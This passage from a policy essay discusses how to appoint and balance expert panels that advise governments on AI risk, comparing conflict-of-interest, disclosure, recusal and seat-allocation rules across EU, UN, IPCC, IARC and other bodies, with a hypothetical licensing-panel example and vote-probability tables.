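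European Commission staff decide whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict, and they can refuse the appointment, keep the member out of particular meetings or drafting work, or require the member to abstain from a vote. Unlike the FDA's staff, they also check candidates' publications and other public information about them. The Commission now lists Bengio among the panel's 60 members, so a long record of public warnings evidently does not disqualify a candidate.

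Under the EU regulation, the panel needs a simple majority of its members to send the AI Office a formal warning about a model, which is 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. But a member in charge of a task needs the support of only a third of the panel to ask the AI Office to demand information from a company. A minority with strong suspicions can therefore start an investigation even if it cannot issue a warning. This fits Che and Kartik's argument that people who disagree with the official have the most reason to look for evidence.

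One person, the chair, is responsible for the International AI Safety Report. Under the procedures that the UK government wrote for the first editions, the chair, Bengio, had the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate a panel to advise the chair. According to the summary of the procedures in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the report will explain disagreements among experts and may note dissenting views. The summary does not mention conflicts of interest or prior positions.

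Britain has also appointed someone shortly after he made a public statement on AI risk. In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". Two months later the government chose him to lead the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. His declaration of interests, published by the UK government, lists his venture capital firm and several directorships, and records that he and the department's most senior official agreed on measures to manage potential conflicts. The entry under other relevant interests is "None declared".

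California's governor, Gavin Newsom, named four advisers in September 2026 to work on independent checks of AI companies and a possible "kill switch" for the most advanced models. The announcement, reproduced in Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026), does not mention disclosure, recusal or the advisers' earlier opinions. In it, all four advisers praise the governor's order or its aims. Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, said the right question was "not whether to govern AI, but how". Anyone who doubts that AI companies need more oversight could fairly object that the panel had settled that point before it met.

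| Body | Who appoints | Disclosure of interests | Prior positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | To the UN, which does not publish the declarations | Not mentioned |
| EU panel | European Commission | Published | Testimony and advocacy posts from the past five years |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair picks writers, governments nominate advisers | Not mentioned in the published summary | Not mentioned in the published summary |
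| California's advisers | Governor | Not mentioned in the announcement | Not mentioned in the announcement |

### How older bodies treat opinions

The US National Academies, which write scientific reports for the government, distinguish conflicts of interest from bias. Their 2003 policy defines a conflict as an interest, usually financial, that could significantly impair a member's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. A person with a relevant conflict may serve only if the conflict is unavoidable and the Academies publicly disclose it. Bias means a strongly held view or close identification with a group. Under the policy, bias alone does not disqualify someone, and a committee may need members with different biases to be competent. The Academies exclude people for bias only if they are so committed to a view that they seem unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

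The Academies also keep people off a committee whose central purpose is to judge their own work, though they may give the committee information. Under these rules, Bengio and LeCun could advise on general AI policy if they had no disqualifying business interests, but Amodei could not. Furberg might well have kept his seat at the 2005 painkiller meeting, because his analysis was only a small part of what the committee had to review.

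Public criticism in 2011 showed the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) why the own-work rule matters. That May, the IPCC announced in a press release that renewable sources could supply almost 80% of the world's energy by 2050. When the full report appeared a month later, the blogger Steve McIntyre noticed that the figure came from a scenario whose lead author, Sven Teske, worked for the campaign group Greenpeace. Teske was also a lead author of the chapter that assessed the scenario. The IPCC's defenders replied that the chapter examined more than 160 scenarios and that many other scientists had worked on it. This answered the charge that Greenpeace had written the report, but did not explain why the press release led with one of the most optimistic results.

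The IPCC had adopted its first conflict-of-interest policy that same month and agreed on procedures for applying it in November. Like the Academies, it handles bias by balancing its teams of authors. Its policy also states that holding a view one believes to be correct, but does not stand to gain from, is not a conflict. The Teske dispute is compatible with this, since the trouble came from an author assessing a scenario that he and his employer had produced. A rule against that would have solved the problem without barring environmentalists.

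At the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, experts with a real or apparent conflict of interest can attend as "invited specialists". They may share what they know in discussion, but they may not chair a meeting, write about the cancer data or take part in the final evaluation. When IARC reviewed the weedkiller glyphosate in 2015, it gave this role to Christopher Portier, a former US government scientist who worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. The working group classed glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. Critics accused Portier of steering the group, although he had no vote.

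Medical guideline panels have gone furthest in limiting the role of experts who have taken positions. *The Vexing Problem of Guidelines and Conflict of Interest* (Guyatt et al., 2010) describes the rules for a set of American guidelines on preventing blood clots. The rules put equal emphasis on financial and intellectual conflicts, and publishing a study on the question could be enough to create an intellectual conflict. Experts with an important conflict could help gather and interpret the evidence, but only members without one could decide on the recommendation. A research methods specialist without conflicts led the work on each chapter.

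Guyatt's and the Academies' approaches differ on whether a committed expert should help to decide. Guyatt's requires enough people who can read the evidence competently but have not taken part in the debate. Medicine has such people, because a statistician who has never treated a blood clot can still judge a clinical trial. AI has no agreed method for estimating the probability of catastrophe from laboratory tests, so an outsider would have much less to go on. The Academies' approach therefore seems more workable for a broad question about AI risk, while Guyatt's fits a narrow one, such as whether a company ran a particular safety test properly.

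### Keeping people out or limiting their role

Exclusion works best when an agency can define the problem in one sentence. The EU's ban on AI company staff settles many disputes in advance. The UN has no such ban, and Oweke counts four of its panel's 40 members with primary posts at large US technology companies. One of them, Joëlle Barral, leads AI research at Google DeepMind, according to the UN, and could not have joined the EU's panel. Bans also deprive panels of knowledge, as the FDA found when its committees lost expertise after 2007. Excluding people for public statements has a similar effect, and no study has found that it improves advice. Such an exclusion is also hard to define in one sentence, because signatories of the various letters disagree about so much.

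Disclosure has smaller drawbacks. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings, and a standing committee at the IPCC reviews them in confidence. They recommend itemised publication for the UN panel. The main risk is that advisers exaggerate more after a disclosure, as they did in the coin-jar experiments. Publishing advisers' opinions adds almost no burden, because the statements are already public. Listing them beside each member's name saves reporters a search and keeps an old letter from surprising the panel after its first meeting.

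Recusal suits an interest that affects one item on an agenda. A member who owns shares in one company can leave the room when the panel discusses that company's model. A general opinion about AI risk is not limited in this way. If signing the one-sentence extinction statement required recusal, a signatory would have to leave for almost everything a panel on catastrophic risk discusses, which would amount to exclusion. Recusal makes more sense for a narrower commitment, such as having called for the withdrawal of the model under review. GAO and others have counted recusals but have not shown whether the remaining members gave better advice, so the evidence for recusal is thin.

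A panel that lets an expert speak but not vote keeps most of what the expert knows. Li's study of grant reviewers suggests why this is attractive, since reviewers close to an applicant's field were both more biased and better informed. But a persuasive speaker without a vote can still influence several members who have one, as critics of the glyphosate review alleged. A non-voting expert can also feel insulted, as Wolfe did when the FDA offered him that status. Agencies can limit this influence by having such experts testify and answer questions in the open session, then leave before the members deliberate. Nobody appears to have compared panels with and without this rule on the same question.

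### Choosing the mixture

Balancing a panel's seats addresses the selection effect directly. The evidence for doing so comes mostly from other settings. For example, US appeals judges voted in a less partisan way when a colleague from the other side sat with them. In Solomon Asch's line-judging experiments in the 1950s, people gave in to a unanimous wrong majority about four times as often as when one other person gave the right answer. A lone sceptic or signatory may therefore speak up much less than one who has an ally on the panel.

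The usual objection to balance is that it gives fringe views more weight than they deserve. The standard example is press coverage of global warming. Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff (2004) studied four leading US newspapers from 1988 to 2002 and found that 53% of the stories gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, although most climate scientists had settled on human causes. A panel balanced in the same way would give half its seats to a small minority and lead the public to think that the experts were evenly split.

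Supporters of balance can reply that seats should follow the spread of opinion among qualified people, which is close to how Judge Murphy reasoned about the vaccine committee. On a panel of 12, a view held by 5% of experts would get 0.6 of a seat, so its supporters would usually testify or submit written evidence without a vote. On AI, both main camps are much larger than that, as the surveys by AI Impacts and Field showed. Far fewer experts share Yampolskiy's near-certainty of disaster, so a proportional panel would probably hear that view from a witness.

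Giving each view seats in proportion to its support among experts requires a fair count of qualified people, and whoever draws up the list can shift the result. A list of machine-learning researchers would produce a different panel from a list of AI safety researchers. Surveys also miss people who refuse to answer. The most an agency can do is set and publish the qualifications before it looks at anyone's opinions. Even with a fair count, the average expert may be mistaken and a small minority right. Accepting written submissions from people without seats is an inexpensive protection against this.

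Drawing names by lot from a qualified pool stops officials from picking the experts they like. Courts do something similar with juries. The UN drew 2,600 applicants, which shows that a prestigious body can attract a large pool. However, a lottery shifts the argument from who is chosen to who qualifies for the pool, and a small panel chosen this way can easily be lopsided. It may also include people who explain themselves badly or have never worked with officials. No agency seems to have compared lotteries with ordinary appointment for expert panels.

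**A neutral chair.** Chairs decide who speaks and how to treat a qualified answer, as the FDA meeting on Celebrex for children showed. IARC does not let invited specialists chair, and Guyatt's rules put an unconflicted methodologist in charge. Three AI bodies, by contrast, have a chair or co-chair known for concern about catastrophe. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, and the members of the UN panel elected him as co-chair. The EU panel's members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has worked for years on catastrophic risk at the University of Cambridge.

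None of this shows that the three chairs handled their panels unfairly. But the chair of a body that writes reports has much more influence than one of 13 voters, especially where the chair has the final say on wording. If an agency reserves only one seat for someone who has taken no public position, it should probably be the chair's. It is hard to find a neutral person who understands the subject well enough to notice when a member is bluffing. A statistician or a retired judge with technical staff might qualify.

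### Recording what members think

A panel can ask its members for numerical estimates before they meet and again after they have talked. This shows how far the panel leaned at the start and whether the discussion changed anyone's estimate. Without these estimates, outsiders see only the result and can attribute it to whichever appointment they dislike. In 2017, Anca Hanea and colleagues reported on a similar forecasting procedure, in which people research a question alone, estimate, discuss, and estimate again privately. Forecasts generally improved after the discussion, but those questions were answered within months, which rarely happens with questions about catastrophic risk.

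Asking for estimates also has a drawback. Deutsch and Gerard's students became harder to sway once they had written down an answer, even on an unsigned sheet. A first estimate could therefore protect a member from a domineering colleague but also make the member slower to accept a good argument. An agency can reduce the second effect by keeping the first round anonymous, so that nobody has to defend a number in front of the others, but judging by the results with unsigned sheets, some of the effect will remain.

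Published dissents show readers what a panel disagreed about. The UN panel is mandated to document both consensus and disagreement. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that it represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that no member has to endorse every point. Readers cannot tell from this who doubted which point, or how many did. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who build the systems. If any of the 40 panel members held the same view, they could have told governments so in a signed paragraph.

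Dissents can weaken a report that needs broad support, and they give an official who dislikes the main conclusion something to quote. Some members may also write dissents for their followers outside the panel. Simultaneous voting led to more open dissent at the FDA, but most panels still reached large majorities, which is mildly encouraging.

### Filling a 12-seat panel on licensing

In this hypothetical example, a government wants advice on whether to require a licence for training the most advanced AI models. An open call with published criteria produces 60 qualified applicants, twelve of whom have signed statements on AI risk. Nine applicants, including three of the signatories, own equity in AI companies. A fourth signatory drafted the proposal on which the government based its rule. The table shows what each group may do.

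| Group | Applicants | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories without equity | 8 | Two voting seats |
| Signatory who drafted the proposal | 1 | Testifies only |
| Public sceptics without equity | 4 | One voting seat |
| Others without equity | 38 | Eight voting seats and the chair |
| Anyone with equity | 9 | Testifies only |

The agency divides the 11 voting seats in proportion to the makeup of the pool. Signatories are a fifth of the pool, which works out to 2.2 seats, so they get two. The agency fills the voting seats by drawing lots within each group. If it drew all 11 members from the whole pool instead, the panel would have no signatory about 11% of the time and four or more about 6% of the time. The agency also appoints a chair who has no public position on AI risk and does not vote, so the 11 voters cannot tie unless someone abstains.

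The ten people limited to testimony answer questions in open session and leave before the members deliberate. Nine have a financial stake in the answer, and the tenth would be judging their own work. Signing a statement does not put anyone in this group. A ban on holding equity will still remove many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, all of whom signed as company staff. The agency should therefore calculate the signatories' share of seats from the whole pool before applying the ban.

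Before the first meeting, the agency publishes the criteria, the method of the draw, and each member's CV, interests and public statements on AI risk. Members then estimate the chance of a catastrophe with the licensing rule and without it, and the agency publishes these first estimates without names. Having both estimates makes it possible to distinguish a member who worries a great deal but thinks a licence useless from one who worries less but thinks it would work. After the discussion, members estimate again and then all vote at once. The agency publishes the votes by name, with reasons and any dissents, along with the witnesses' evidence and holdings.

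Suppose that 40% of all experts favour the licence, and that support for it correlates with worry about catastrophe at 0.5, as in the earlier model of signatories. About 69% of signatories and 33% of other experts would then vote yes. The next table compares the proportional rule for choosing voters with two others, assuming that members vote independently and that six votes make a majority.

| Rule for the 11 voting seats | Signatories | Expected yes votes | Chance of a majority for the licence |
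|---|---|---|---|
| Seats follow the pool | 2 | 4.4 | 23% |
| No signatories | 0 | 3.6 | 12% |
| Signatories get nearly half | 5 | 5.4 | 48% |

A panel of 11 drawn at random from the whole field would back the licence about 25% of the time, which is close to the figure for the proportional panel. Barring signatories halves the chance of a majority, and treating the two groups as equal sides doubles it. An official who wanted a particular answer could therefore make it much more likely by choosing between two rules that both sound fair. The gaps between the rules shrink if members respond to the same evidence, just as they shrank with the fixed votes on a panel of 13.

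Letting equity holders vote could matter more than either alternative. Suppose that two of them replace two non-signatories on the proportional panel and always vote for their companies' interests. The chance of a majority for licensing falls from 23% to 10% if licensing hurts those companies, and rises to 54% if it protects them from competitors. Few shareholders would vote so consistently for their companies, but the agency could not easily predict even which way they would lean.

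The Commission took almost a year to recruit the EU panel, opening its call on 16 June 2025 and announcing the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The UN took less than five months from its open call to the Assembly's vote. The Commission also keeps a reserve list of qualified applicants who did not get a seat. An agency that kept such a list up to date, with applicants' interests and public statements on file, could appoint a new panel for each question within weeks, so no single set of appointments would shape its advice for years.
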